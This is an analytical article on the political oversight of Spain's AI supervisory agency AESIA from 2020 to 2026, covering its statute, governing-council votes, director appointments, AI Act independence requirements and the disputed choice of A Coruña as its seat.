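# AESIA and its parent ministry: political oversight of Spain's AI supervisory agency from 2020 to 2026

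## How the agency is attached to the ministry and who controls it

The Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) is Spain's supervisory agency for artificial intelligence, based in A Coruña, in the north-west. It checks that AI systems comply with Spanish and European law, and can carry out inspections and impose penalties. Most of this law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which prohibits some uses of AI, sets conditions for high-risk systems and leaves most enforcement to authorities in each member state. AESIA also gives advice and training, and promotes test environments where developers can try new systems. The Spanish government approved its statute in August 2023, about ten months before the EU adopted the AI Act.

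AESIA is a state agency (*agencia estatal*), a public body with its own legal personality, assets and management that carries out government policy under a ministry. Parliament chose that form in the budget law for 2022. The agency's statute, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, sets out the rules. The agency is attached to the ministry through *adscripción*, which means that the ministry directs and oversees it but the agency remains a separate legal person. The statute still uses the ministry's 2023 name, Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, while AESIA's *Información Institucional* gives the current one, Digital Transformation and Civil Service. Under both names, the agency is attached through the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, the level just below the minister.

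### From the minister to the director

Under Article 12 of the statute, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI is also AESIA's president, with no separate appointment or term. The Council of Ministers appoints and dismisses secretaries of state, so when it replaces this one, it changes AESIA's president by the same decree.

The president legally represents the agency, signs agreements that bind it, convenes and chairs its board (the Governing Council, or *Consejo Rector*), and issues the "resolutions and directives" that its work requires (article 13). The director, a full-time official with the rank of director-general, manages the agency day to day, hiring staff, awarding contracts and spending the budget. Article 23 places the director under the Presidency.

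The ministry and AESIA's president can also delegate powers down this chain. BOE's *Orden TDF/774/2025, de 11 de julio, de delegación de competencias* (2025) delegated some of the ministry's powers to the agency. Within AESIA, the president may delegate functions to the director or the general secretary, and the agency issued a resolution on delegated powers that August, BOE's *Resolución de 25 de agosto de 2025* (2025). Under Law 40/2015, Spain's general law on the public sector, a body that delegates a power can take it back at any time, and decisions made under the delegation legally count as that body's own. The July order therefore did not make AESIA more independent, although it gave the agency more to do.

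Three ministers and two secretaries of state have held the posts above the director since 2020.

| Minister | Period at the digital ministry | Secretary of state (AESIA's president once the agency had a statute) |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia Calviño | 2020 to November 2023 | Carme Artigas |
| José Luis Escrivá | November 2023 to September 2024 | Carme Artigas until December 2023, then María González Veracruz |
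| Óscar López | From September 2024 | María González Veracruz |

On 13 December 2023, ESMARTCITY (2023) listed the members of the first Governing Council, with Artigas as president. A ministry release of 14 February 2025 names López as minister (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2025), and González Veracruz signed a resolution as the council's president on 27 May 2025 (BOE, 2025). A new director took over in December 2025, while López was minister.

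### Counting the votes on the Governing Council

The council has nine voting members. The president and the director are members by virtue of their posts. Four members represent the digital ministry, one the finance ministry and one the industry ministry, all with at least the rank of deputy director-general. The last member is an AI expert "in representation of the ecosystem", whom two government advisory bodies propose jointly. The digital minister appoints the ordinary members, including the two from other ministries and the expert (article 15). The agency's general secretary attends and speaks but has no vote. Casadomo (2025) reports the same membership when the council met in A Coruña in February 2025, with six ministry representatives, one expert and the director alongside the president.

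Decisions need a majority of the members present or represented, which is five votes when all nine attend. The president and the digital ministry's four representatives can therefore pass any proposal, even if the director, the expert and the finance and industry representatives all oppose it. If one of the ministry's four is absent without giving a proxy, the president can break the resulting four-four tie. The ministry loses only if one of its representatives votes with the other side (four against five) or if two are absent without proxies (three against four). Article 15 sets no term of office for these members either, so nothing in it obliges a new minister to keep a predecessor's representatives.

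The quorum rules also give the digital ministry an advantage. On first call, a meeting needs the president, the secretary and half of the eight ordinary members. The ministry has the president and four of the ordinary members, so its side could hold a valid meeting with only the secretary, who has no vote, also present. On second call, which may follow an hour later, a third of the ordinary members is enough. The other four ordinary members are the director, the expert and the representatives of finance and industry. Together they can demand a meeting, but they cannot win a vote if the ministry's side attends.

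The council's functions, listed in article 16, cover top appointments, the draft budget, the list of posts, the annual accounts, action plans and the "superior" supervision of the agency's work. Individual inspections and fines are not on the list. The ministry's majority on the council therefore lets it steer the agency and choose its managers, but it can influence a particular case only indirectly.

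AlgorithmWatch's *What to expect from Europe's first AI oversight agency* (February 2023) criticised the plan as very friendly to industry, with little space for civil society. The single outside seat does little to address that complaint, because the statute of August 2023 reserved one vote in nine for the whole "ecosystem" and none specifically for civil society.

### How a director is appointed or removed

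Only the president can propose a candidate for the council to appoint. The candidate must have the qualifications, experience and skills the job requires, "in particular" in AI (article 23.3), but no open competition or shortlist is required. The council then votes, with the president taking part. The digital ministry has the five votes needed to approve the appointment.

The director is removed by the same procedure, in which the president proposes the dismissal and a majority of the council approves it (article 16.1.e). Neither article 16 nor article 23 sets a fixed term or lists grounds for dismissal, so the president need not show misconduct, incapacity or poor results. Even if the director, who sits on the council, could vote on their own dismissal, they would lose by five to four. A dismissed director stays in post until a successor takes over, which prevents a gap in management but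 gives the director no right to keep the job.

Article 36 sets tighter rules for the general secretary, the heads of the two subdirectorates and the head of the director's support unit, but it does not cover the director. These managers must be career civil servants of the highest grade, selected for professional competence and experience, and the agency may use a specialised selection body that draws up a reasoned list of three candidates. The council also appoints and dismisses these managers, but only when the director proposes it. The digital ministry therefore cannot use its majority on the council to remove a subdirector whom the director wants to keep, though it can replace the director first. The consolidated text in the BOE lists no amendments to any of these rules.

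A new secretary of state becomes the agency's president on taking office and can call a council meeting with 48 hours' notice. An incoming government could therefore have a new president in place and a council vote on a new director within days of taking over the ministry, without changing the law.

Only the president can propose dismissing the director, so neither the finance and industry ministries nor a council majority opposed to the director can start a dismissal on their own. This protects the president's choice of director, but a director who loses the president's confidence has no protection.

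### Guidelines, contract, money and reports

The most direct means of control is article 24.1.a, which requires the director to run the agency in line with the objectives of its management contract and the digital ministry's guidelines for action. The article does not limit what those guidelines may cover or require them to be published. A minister could issue a guideline telling AESIA to prioritize advising companies over inspecting them, without a vote in the council.

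The management contract lasts four years and sets the agency's objectives, expected results, maximum staff numbers and resources, along with the consequences for managers who miss their targets. The director drafts it and the president takes it to the council, which may amend it. The digital and finance ministries then approve it by joint order within three months. If they do not, the previous contract stays in force (article 39). For AESIA's first years, when there is no previous contract, the statute provides instead for an initial action plan, with staff bonuses under the ministry's own rules. Once a contract exists, the digital ministry also checks whether the agency is meeting it (article 50.3).

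The agency's budget also goes through the digital ministry. Each year the council approves a draft, which the ministry examines and passes to the finance ministry for inclusion in the general state budget that the government submits to parliament. The agency can move money between most headings within its total, but staff costs have a binding ceiling. It can borrow only to cover temporary cash shortages, up to five per cent of its budget. Until parliament has approved a budget for AESIA, the ministry pays the agency's expenses from its own budget. Article 42 allows other income, including fees, private donations and sponsorship, and the council needs the ministry's prior authorisation to set prices. Private money would make the agency less dependent on the ministry, but could make it dependent on companies it supervises if they were among the donors.

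The agency reports to the Cortes, the Spanish parliament, indirectly. The Governing Council approves an annual report on the agency's activity, and the president sends it to the Cortes through the ministry (article 13.l). Outside bodies have a larger role in financial control. The Court of Auditors examines the accounts, and the state's internal auditors, who answer to the finance ministry, monitor spending. A Control Commission inside the agency must verify, among other things, that the agency works impartially and independently, but the president proposes its three members from among those of the Governing Council.

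### What protects the agency

The statute offers two main protections against these levers. Article 8 lists "technical independence" among the agency's principles and adds that AESIA acts with full autonomy in performing its functions. An inspector whose superior ordered a finding that the evidence did not support could cite the article, and so could a company that challenged the result in court. But the article bases technical independence on the training, specialisation and professional responsibility of the staff, and its preceding paragraph defines "autonomy" as the capacity to manage the means at the agency's disposal to reach agreed objectives. The statute does not ban instructions from the government, and article 24 expressly allows for guidelines.

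Under Article 9.3, decisions by the council, the president or the director exhaust the administrative route, so nobody can appeal them to the minister (tax matters follow a separate procedure). For example, anyone who objected to the resolution that González Veracruz signed in May 2025 could ask the same body to reconsider within a month or go to the administrative courts within two. A company therefore cannot ask the minister to cancel a fine on appeal. However, the president, one of the three authorities whose decisions are final in this way, is a member of the minister's own team.

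The staffing rules provide a less visible protection. Under article 28, only civil servants may carry out work that involves public authority, and Spanish career civil servants have secure jobs that do not depend on the minister. The staff who prepare a case are therefore harder to remove than the person who directs them.

### A state agency beside an independent authority

Spanish law has another model for supervisors, the independent administrative authority. Article 109 of Law 40/2015 describes these authorities as bodies that externally regulate or supervise an economic sector or activity, where the work requires functional independence or special autonomy from the central administration. Supervising AI systems fits that description well. A state agency, by contrast, exercises its powers to carry out programmes under the government's public policies, and article 1.2 of AESIA's statute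 describes the agency in those terms.

The Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), the data protection authority, belongs to the independent group despite the word "agency" in its name. Its legal service explained the difference in a report on the government's draft AI bill, AEPD (2026). Under article 4 of its statute, the AEPD acts with full independence from the government, and neither its staff nor the members of its governing bodies may seek or accept instructions from any public or private entity. Its president also has protections that AESIA's director lacks. Under the 2018 data protection law, the government nominates the president after a public call, and a committee of Congress ratifies the choice by a qualified majority. The president serves a five-year term and can be removed early only on listed grounds.

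AESIA's structure is the ordinary one for a state agency, not a special means of keeping control of AI policy. Under the statute that the weather agency AEMET received in April 2026, a secretary of state is president and the council names the director on the president's proposal. The preamble (BOE, 2026) presents this separation of governing from executive functions as the model of Law 40/2015. Defenders of AESIA's structure can also fairly argue that it keeps a minister answerable to parliament for what the agency does. The comparison with AEMET is limited, however, because AEMET mainly produces forecasts, while AESIA has to judge the conduct of others, including public bodies, and can punish companies.

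### The independence requirement in the AI Act

Article 70.1 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Whether a body under a secretary of state can meet that standard depends on what it must be independent of.

The case for AESIA starts from the freedom the Act leaves to governments. Jove Villares (2025), in *La gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial*, notes that member states decide the design, number and organisation of their authorities, within the limits of EU law. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) also finds that states have leeway in choosing authorities, and mentions that in France a unit of the economy ministry's directorate-general for enterprises already acts as the liaison office for market surveillance. The Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which is mainly concerned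 with keeping inspectors independent of manufacturers. Its wording on independence is also weaker than that of the EU's data protection regulation, which demands "complete independence" and forbids authorities from taking instructions. Article 74.8 applies that stricter standard to certain high-risk AI systems in policing, border control, justice and elections, which must be supervised by data protection authorities or bodies with equivalent guarantees. This provision would add little if article 70.1 already required the same of every authority.

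The case against this arrangement draws on *Commission v Germany*, a 2010 ruling in which the EU Court of Justice held that regional governments' scrutiny of data protection authorities was unlawful because the mere risk of political influence was enough to hinder independent decisions. In a passage on the European AI Board, where national authorities meet, Jove Villares says the court's reasoning on independence can be applied to AI supervision. He also criticises the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, for lacking safeguards against interference, and calls it a bad precedent for the EU to hold itself to a lower standard than it imposes on member states. That criticism is directed at the EU, but if being part of the Commission's hierarchy disqualifies the AI Office as an independent supervisor, a national agency whose president is a senior government official has a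 similar difficulty, though its separate legal personality lessens it.

The AEPD takes an intermediate position. Its lawyers read article 70.1 as a general requirement of independence for all market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check AI systems against the Act, and article 74.8 as a special, stronger requirement. They objected to clauses in the draft bill that would let AESIA issue binding coordination decisions to the AEPD, or provide technical assistance when the AEPD lacked resources, because either would make an independent authority depend on another body. They also argued that new duties without new money would undermine independence. The exemptions they asked for would apply to independent administrative authorities, which AESIA is not. The report does not find AESIA itself in breach of article 70.

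On the wording alone, the defenders have the stronger case, because article 70.1 does not oblige Spain to make AESIA as independent as the AEPD. But it does require AESIA to be impartial in practice, which depends on the ministry using its powers to issue guidelines and replace the director at will with restraint. Such restraint is easier to believe in when AESIA investigates a private company than when it examines a system belonging to a government department or to the digital ministry itself. The draft bill would add to this difficulty by making a directorate-general in the same Secretariat of State the notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Article 70.1 also applies to that authority, which would lack even AESIA's separate legal personality.

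## The founding of the agency under Calviño and Artigas, 2020 to November 2023

In January 2020, while forming a coalition government, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez put economic and digital policy into one Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation under Nadia Calviño, who was also a deputy prime minister. Inside the ministry he created the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, and Carme Artigas, a technology executive, became its head. The secretariat, which links AESIA to the government, predates the agency's statute by more than three years.

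Calviño, the minister responsible for AI policy, rose from third to first deputy prime minister by July 2021. Her ministry ran the AI part of the recovery plan, through which Spain spent the EU money granted after the Covid-19 pandemic. The national AI strategy of December 2020 had a budget of €600 million, and officials hoped it would bring total investment to as much as €3 billion.

Supervision began as a small part of a programme for economic growth. The strategy is Reform 1 of the recovery plan's Component 16. AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), the agency's initial action plan, lists the component's aims as making Spain a leading country in AI, creating skilled jobs, raising productivity and supporting sectors such as tourism, farming and energy. The strategy also provided for a mechanism to check that AI was safe and reliable, and for an ethical and legal framework.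 The government presented AESIA as fulfilling that part of the strategy.

### From the strategy to the statute

A Spanish state agency needs a law to create it and then a statute, approved by royal decree, to organise it. The budget law for 2022, passed on 28 December 2021, only authorised the government to promote a law creating AESIA. That budget also included €5 million to set up the agency, ESMARTCITY reported. Parliament created the agency a year later, through an additional provision in the start-ups law of 21 December 2022. Both provisions were part of much larger laws, so parliament did not vote on a bill devoted to the agency. The budget law for 2023, passed on 23 December 2022, gave Calviño's ministry €5 million for AI supervision.

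The Council of Ministers approved the statute on 22 August 2023, a month after the general election of 23 July. Sánchez's government was then a caretaker government, until parliament re-elected him in November. The law on the government limits a caretaker cabinet to ordinary business unless urgency or the general interest justifies more, and bars it from sending bills to parliament.

No objection to the statute on this ground is known, although one could have been made. The statute gave the digital ministry its majority on the Governing Council and set no fixed term for the director, lasting choices that a caretaker government might have left to its successor. The defence is stronger, because the government was carrying out the previous parliament's decision that the agency should exist, and a royal decree needs no parliamentary vote.

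EU law did not yet require any of this. Under the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, each member state would have to choose a "national supervisory authority", and Spain was preparing for that duty. ESMARTCITY (2023) presented the statute as a step ahead of the regulation.

### Why a state agency

An initial action plan has to explain why a new body's legal form was chosen over the alternatives. The first annex of AESIA's plan compares a state agency with a public business entity, a state-owned company, and management inside the ministry under the looser spending rules that Spain adopted in 2020 for recovery funds.

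A public business entity earns most of its income in the market and works largely under private law, so the form suits a railway operator better than an inspectorate. A state-owned company also depends mainly on market income and can exercise public powers only if a law grants them. A unit inside the ministry would have had public powers, but it would have lost any money not committed by the end of the year, and auditors would have checked some of its spending in advance. A state agency can carry a surplus forward and spend without that prior check.

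Almost all of this concerns management. One of the main reasons the annex gives for the choice is the need to spend recovery funds within tight EU deadlines. Its list of benefits includes reusing assets, a common technological model and sustainable digital services, but not impartial inspection. One cell of the table refers to the SGAD, the central government's IT department, which suggests that officials had adapted an analysis written for another body.

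The table in the August 2024 revision has no column for an independent administrative authority such as the AEPD. Officials in the Secretariat of State wrote in 2023 that the study had also considered this form, but they had preferred a state agency for its flexibility. They added that attachment to the Secretariat would let AESIA reuse its AI specialists. That was an advantage for a new body in a field with few experts. But the published comparison contains no argument for rejecting independence, although whether to make the agency independent is the most important question for a body that can fine companies and inspect ministries.

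### Planned staff and costs

The plan provided for 23 staff in 2023 and 41 from 2024 onwards, unless the agency gained new powers. It budgeted €1.45 million for 2023, including about €600,000 for staff. For 2024 it budgeted €2.51 million for staff and €2.49 million for everything else, including €1.17 million for studies and technical work. The 2024 total is exactly €5 million, the amount in the ministry's 2023 budget, so officials probably based the plan on the money available rather than on an estimate of the work.

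Only 15 of the 41 posts were in the agency's two subdirectorates, one for reports and testing infrastructure and the other for certification, trends, coordination and training. The other 26 were in the director's office, the general secretariat and the legal, financial, personnel and general affairs divisions. The plan left few people to examine AI systems, although a new public body needs such services whatever its size.

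Most of the staff would come from the ministry, and many would have to move to A Coruña. The plan therefore included relocation incentives and set aside about €280,000 for moves in 2024. Under the plan, the Governing Council would hold its first session within 15 days of the statute taking effect. The council was not in place until December 2023, after Calviño had given up the digital portfolio, so it was too late to meet that year's staffing targets.

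### The choice of A Coruña

The government chose the agency's seat before parliament had created the agency. A March 2022 decree allowed this and set up a procedure for locating new state bodies, intended to spread them beyond Madrid. BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022) records how the procedure went.

The Council of Ministers opened the competition on 13 September 2022 and declared it urgent two weeks later. Its main reasons were that the 2022 budget law called for progress on the agency that year and that the draft AI Act allowed member states only three months to choose an authority. The second reason no longer applied once the final Act gave them until August 2025.

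Fourteen municipalities applied on time to host the agency. Onda and Sant Cugat del Vallès applied late and blamed technical problems with the ministry's website. The consultative commission that ran the competition, chaired by the Ministry of Territorial Policy, could not rule out a fault, so it admitted both, bringing the total to 16 candidates. The criteria covered territorial cohesion, the building on offer, transport, local universities and companies working on AI, and support for staff who moved.

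Calviño's ministry then assessed all the bids and placed A Coruña, Alicante and Granada in the top group. On 5 December the commission recommended A Coruña, unanimously according to ESMARTCITY, and the Council of Ministers approved the choice the same day. The commission praised A Coruña's air and rail links, university research, AI companies and building, which was five times the minimum size. The government also hoped to attract skilled workers to Galicia and encourage cooperation with northern Portugal.

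Granada objected most strongly. Its mayor, Francisco Cuenca, had presented the bid as backed by every public and private institution in the city, according to the Ayuntamiento de Granada. The city council and the University of Granada each challenged the decision in the Supreme Court, as BOE's *Resolución de 16 de marzo de 2023* (2023) shows. A local association, Juntos por Granada, also appealed. The Objective's *El TS admite el recurso de una asociación de Granada* reported the association's claim that Calviño, who comes from A Coruña, had "induced" the choice.

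The procedure left Calviño's ministry open to the suspicion that it had favored her birthplace, A Coruña, although her birthplace alone does not prove this. The rules called for a report from the body that would occupy the seat. AESIA did not yet exist, so the ministry wrote the report in its place, and Calviño was also one of the two ministers who proposed the final decision to the cabinet. Party loyalty is a weaker explanation for Granada's defeat, because both cities had Socialist mayors at the time. The government also gave the new space agency to Seville that day (Ministerio de Política Territorial, 2022), so choosing Granada for AESIA would have put both agencies in Andalusia.

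The scores do not clearly support Granada's complaint either. A table on the website of El Independiente de Granada, a local newspaper, converts the official verbal ratings into points out of 87. A Coruña gets 83.6, Alicante 83.5 and Granada 79. Granada lost points on its building and on the detail it gave about companies and research groups. A slightly different conversion could put Alicante ahead of A Coruña, but Granada is more than four points behind both.

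About a year after the decision, the Supreme Court issued a ruling that kept the agency in A Coruña. The court had earlier rejected a request from Granada's city council because it saw no risk of an irreversible situation. Granada's mayor, by then Marifrán Carazo of the Partido Popular, called the ruling "unjust", according to Ahora Granada's *La alcaldesa de Granada califica la sentencia del Supremo sobre la Aesia*. The provincial and regional governments called the original choice partisan.

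The digital ministry and A Coruña did not sign the agreement handing over La Terraza, the agency's headquarters, until 18 June 2024. Mayte Ledo was secretary of state on that date, according to a photo caption from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024). She held the post, which carried AESIA's presidency, after Artigas and before María González Veracruz.

### Artigas's priorities

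Under Artigas, the Secretariat of State wanted Spain to be the first EU country with an AI supervisor. It succeeded, but had to design the agency around a draft of the AI Act. The action plan assumes one national supervisory authority, whereas the final Act divides the work between market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities, and lets member states name several of each.

For the years before the Act applied, the Secretariat planned a largely advisory agency. One priority was voluntary certification. AESIA would design a quality seal for responsible AI, accredit the bodies that awarded it and give prizes to organisations that earned it. The plan's stated aim was to strengthen trust while "avoiding over-regulation and allowing innovation". The plan also included an energy certificate for AI models.

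Another priority was the regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment where companies could try out the draft Act's requirements. The Secretariat developed it directly, for up to 12 AI providers, and intended to turn the results into public guides for smaller companies. The caretaker government approved the sandbox's rules by royal decree on 8 November 2023. The sandbox gave officials practical experience of high-risk systems before they had to inspect any.

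Officials also wanted AESIA to become a think tank before it began supervising AI. Their models included Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the AI Now Institute in New York and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. All three were advisory or research bodies with no power to inspect or fine companies.

The EU timetable explains much of this order. Until the Act applied, AESIA had no European AI rules to enforce, and under the plan it could issue only non-binding reports on private companies' systems. It could examine public administrations' systems on its own initiative and issue binding reports on them. Artigas's team was still free to decide how the agency should prepare, and could have used the time to recruit and train inspectors. Instead, it planned two subdirectorates with neither "inspection" nor "enforcement" in their names.

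### The AI Act negotiations and the question of conflict

Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, from July to December 2023. Artigas led the Council's side in the final negotiations with the European Parliament on the AI Act. The two sides disagreed mainly over police use of facial recognition and the rules for general-purpose AI models. They reached a political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December, less than three weeks after José Luis Escrivá took over the digital ministry and shortly before Artigas resigned.

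Artigas was therefore negotiating the law while president of an agency that would enforce it. Governments often negotiate EU rules that their own agencies will apply, and a Council presidency has to speak for all the member states. This overlap may have helped AESIA, because the people designing the agency knew the text well.

The combination of promotion and supervision is harder to defend. Artigas's Secretariat gave public money to companies that AESIA might later have to investigate. One programme funded AI research projects worth €10 million to €20 million each, and large firms took part. The Secretariat's deputy director-general for grants was in charge of the AESIA project and sat on the agency's first Governing Council. If one of those projects had later broken the AI Act, the same few officials would have had a reason to protect the investment and a say in how the supervisor worked.

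AlgorithmWatch's complaint that the plan favoured industry was similar to this criticism, but it concerned the agency's design rather than Artigas personally. The Secretariat answered that companies would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it, so promotion and supervision served the same end. This argument is plausible for guides, training and test environments, but not for cases where enforcing the law would halt a project the ministry had funded. No such case could arise before Calviño's ministry lost the digital portfolio in November 2023, because the AI Act was not yet law and AESIA had no director or inspectors.

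## Escrivá's ministry and the start of operations, November 2023 to September 2024

When Pedro Sánchez formed a new government in November 2023, BOE's *Real Decreto 829/2023, de 20 de noviembre* (2023) abolished the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation and created a separate Ministry of Digital Transformation. Calviño kept the economy portfolio. José Luis Escrivá, an economist who had been minister for social security and migration since 2020, took over the new ministry and with it AESIA.

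The minister responsible for AI policy now had no other portfolio, which Newsbook (2024) interpreted as a sign that the government wanted to push digitalisation harder. But unlike his predecessor, Escrivá was not also first deputy prime minister.

Escrivá's ministry had a single portfolio for less than six weeks. On 29 December, Sánchez moved the civil service and public administration from the finance ministry to Escrivá's through BOE's *Real Decreto 1230/2023, de 29 de diciembre* (2023). This technically abolished Escrivá's ministry and created another, so BOE's *Real Decreto 1236/2023, de 29 de diciembre* (2023) removed him from the old post the same day. He stayed on as head of the new Ministry for Digital Transformation and Civil Service.

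### What the decrees changed for AESIA

AESIA's statute was less than three months old, but the parent ministry it named no longer existed. Under two general clauses of the November decree, any legal reference to an abolished body now meant its successor, and public bodies followed their policy area to its new ministry. A further decree of 5 December, BOE (2023), kept existing attachments in force. AESIA's link to the government depended on these clauses until BOE's *Real Decreto 210/2024, de 27 de febrero* (2024) attached the agency by name to the new ministry, through the same Secretariat of State as before.

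The decrees did not change the number of seats on the Governing Council either. The economy ministry's four seats passed to Escrivá's ministry. The statute gives the finance seat to the "Ministry of Finance and Civil Service", whose powers went to two different ministries in December, and the successor clause, read literally, does not settle which of them inherited the seat. The finance ministry is the sensible answer, since nearly all the other functions the statute assigns to that ministry concern budgets and property. If Escrivá's ministry had claimed the seat, it would have had a fifth representative and hardly any outside check on the council.

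The ministry's new responsibility for the civil service mattered more in practice. Most of AESIA's future staff would be civil servants, and the minister who oversaw the agency now also proposed the government's civil service policy, which could in principle have made recruitment easier. But the ministry was now also responsible for public administration as a whole, and the February decree placed the state's IT department under its new secretariat for the civil service. Because AESIA is supposed to examine AI systems that public bodies use, it became more likely to have to judge its own minister's work.

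The same decree describes the Secretariat of State's job mainly as promoting digitalisation. One of its directorates-general draws up and evaluates the national AI strategy, and another unit awards grants. The secretary of state also chairs Red.es, a public body that runs digitalisation programmes. The reorganisation therefore did not change the mixture of promotion and supervision that Artigas had managed.

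### The first council and the change of president

The statute came into force on 3 September 2023 and allowed three months to set up the Governing Council. The ministry announced the members about ten days after that deadline, with Artigas as president. ESMARTCITY listed one official each from the finance and industry ministries, and Nuria Oliver, who directs the ELLIS Alicante research foundation, as the outside expert. By elimination, the digital ministry's four seats went to Agustina Piedrabuena, an adviser in the ministry; Aleida Alcaide, who coordinated European funds; Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, who ran the Secretariat's grants; and Carlos Escudero.

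Escudero was head of IT for the social security system, in the ministry that Escrivá had just left, rather than an official of the digital ministry. The statute allows this because it requires the ministry's four representatives to hold a certain rank but not to work there. His appointment gave the council someone with experience of running large public systems, which was useful for a new supervisory agency, but AESIA might one day inspect those same systems. It also suggests that Escrivá was already using his power to appoint members.

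Artigas announced her resignation on 19 December. The Council of Ministers formally dismissed her on 27 December, on Escrivá's proposal, in BOE's *Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre* (2023). Her post, which carried AESIA's presidency, was then vacant for 13 days. During a vacancy, the statute lets the highest-ranking member chair the council, but its article on the council does not give that member the president's other powers, such as proposing a director.

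The government appointed Mayte Ledo to succeed Artigas as president on 9 January 2024, through BOE's *Real Decreto 40/2024, de 9 de enero* (2024). María González Veracruz was secretary of state for telecommunications in the same ministry until September 2024, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *María González Veracruz y Antonio Hernando, nuevos secretarios de Estado* (2024), and had no formal role in AESIA while Escrivá was minister.

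Ledo was an economist who had worked at the bank BBVA. Newsbook (2024) reported that she had directed Escrivá's private office at the social security ministry. BOE's *Real Decreto 888/2023, de 22 de noviembre* (2023) appointed her to the same role at the digital ministry, which she held until her promotion. Artigas had designed the agency under another minister and had her own standing in the field. Ledo had spent her government career working closely with Escrivá, so the change probably brought the agency closer to the minister, although its legal position stayed the same.

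The Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Clara Mapelli and Mayte Ledo, new Secretaries of State* (2024) shows that Piedrabuena became Escrivá's head of office the day Ledo was promoted. If Piedrabuena kept her council seat, the minister's current and former chief aides held two of the votes on AESIA's board.

### Six months without a director

The statute also required the council to appoint a director at its first session, on the president's proposal. Taken literally, this left no room for a competition, because the council would have to set the rules for one and did not exist before that session. The ministry chose to hold a competition anyway, and said in December that the council would meet within weeks to settle the requirements and procedure, and would then invite applications. This breached the timetable but was defensible, since the alternative was for Artigas to pick a director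 herself days before she resigned.

Most of the delay, however, came before the open competition began. The council appointed the director on 12 June 2024, more than six months after the statutory deadline of 3 December 2023, and about two thirds of that time had passed when applications opened on 8 April. The vacancy after Artigas left accounts for less than two weeks of the delay. The longest stretch was the three months between Ledo's appointment and the call for candidates, when the ministry had a president in place and a council to convene. Ledo may have needed time to take over the project, and the ministry was still settling its own structure until late February, but neither seems to fully explain the wait.

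The ministry's announcement of the eventual appointment mentions no acting director, and the statute provided almost no way to have one. Under article 24.6, the heads of the agency's executive units stand in for an absent director. But the council can appoint those heads only when the director proposes them, so an agency that has never had a director has nobody to stand in. The council had the same problem with its secretary, without whom it cannot validly meet. The secretary must be the agency's general secretary or somebody the director designates, and AESIA had neither a general secretary nor a director. The council presumably relied on the general law on public boards, which article 17 applies to its work.

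In practice, AESIA's president and the staff of the Secretariat of State must have run its affairs, with the ministry paying its bills. For its first six months, the agency had a separate legal personality and a board but, as far as its rules show, no management of its own.

The lack of a director also delayed the management contract. The statute published in the BOE gives the council three months from its creation to approve a proposal for the contract, which the director has to draft. That period ended around March 2024, before AESIA had a director, and the August 2024 revision of the agency's initial action plan still treats the proposal as work to be done. Until there was a contract, the agency had no agreed objectives to cite in its defence if the ministry changed its mind. Recruitment and the appointment of the subdirectors also had to wait until well after the date by which the founders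 had planned to have 23 staff.

None of this put Spain in breach of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and whose first prohibitions applied six months later. But Spain lost preparation time. It had created AESIA early to get ahead of the EU deadlines, and the agency had nobody to run it for a good part of the time gained.

### The selection of Ignasi Belda

The call of 8 April gave people until 9 May to express interest. Candidates needed academic and technical experience in AI, including foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses), as well as management skills and knowledge of law and ethics. They also had to be able to build a network among leaders in business, universities and public institutions. Industry contacts were an asset while the agency was giving advice in its first years, but a more doubtful qualification once it had to fine some of the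 same companies. The published profile did not ask for experience of inspection or enforcement.

In April, ESMARTCITY reported that a selection panel appointed by AESIA's president would assess each application individually, and that the president would take the chosen candidate to the council after the panel's decision. The Ministry for Digital Transformation's *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024) describes a smaller role for the experts, who advised the president after a technical evaluation of "a selection of candidates" from the 106 applicants. The release does not identify the experts or who narrowed the field, and it gives no scores.

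The competition was still more open than the statute required. But the experts' advice did not bind the president, and outsiders cannot check whether she followed it. The council, which has a built-in ministry majority, then approved her proposal on 12 June. Ledo signed the official notice, BOE's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024), as secretary of state, and the press release presented the selection as completed by the ministry.

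The director they chose, Ignasi Belda, was a computer engineer with doctorates in AI and technology law. He had run the Barcelona Science Park and in 2019 had founded MiWEndo Solutions, which developed a device to help doctors detect colon polyps. The ministry's account of his career includes no ties to a political party or to Escrivá's circle. On this appointment the arrangement worked better than its critics might have expected, although Belda was chosen for his strengths as a scientist and entrepreneur rather than as a regulator.

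### What the ministry asked of the agency

On 14 May 2024, a month before the appointment, the government approved a new AI strategy with three axes. The first covered capacity, including supercomputers, data storage and ALIA, a family of public Spanish AI models. The second was about getting companies and the public sector to use AI. The third called for transparent, responsible and "humanistic" AI, and under it AESIA was to supervise, certify and encourage debate.

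About a month later the government gave more detail in a set of slides, La Moncloa's *AESIA*, which listed five tasks for the agency. AESIA would be a "Think & Do Tank" that studied trends and risks and informed the public. It would also carry out the duties in the AI Act, work with the EU's AI institutions, promote innovation through a sandbox, and take part in the international debate on AI. The immediate priorities were to hire specialists quickly enough to reach a critical mass, build relations with the main organisations in the field, set up the sandbox and evaluate ALIA.

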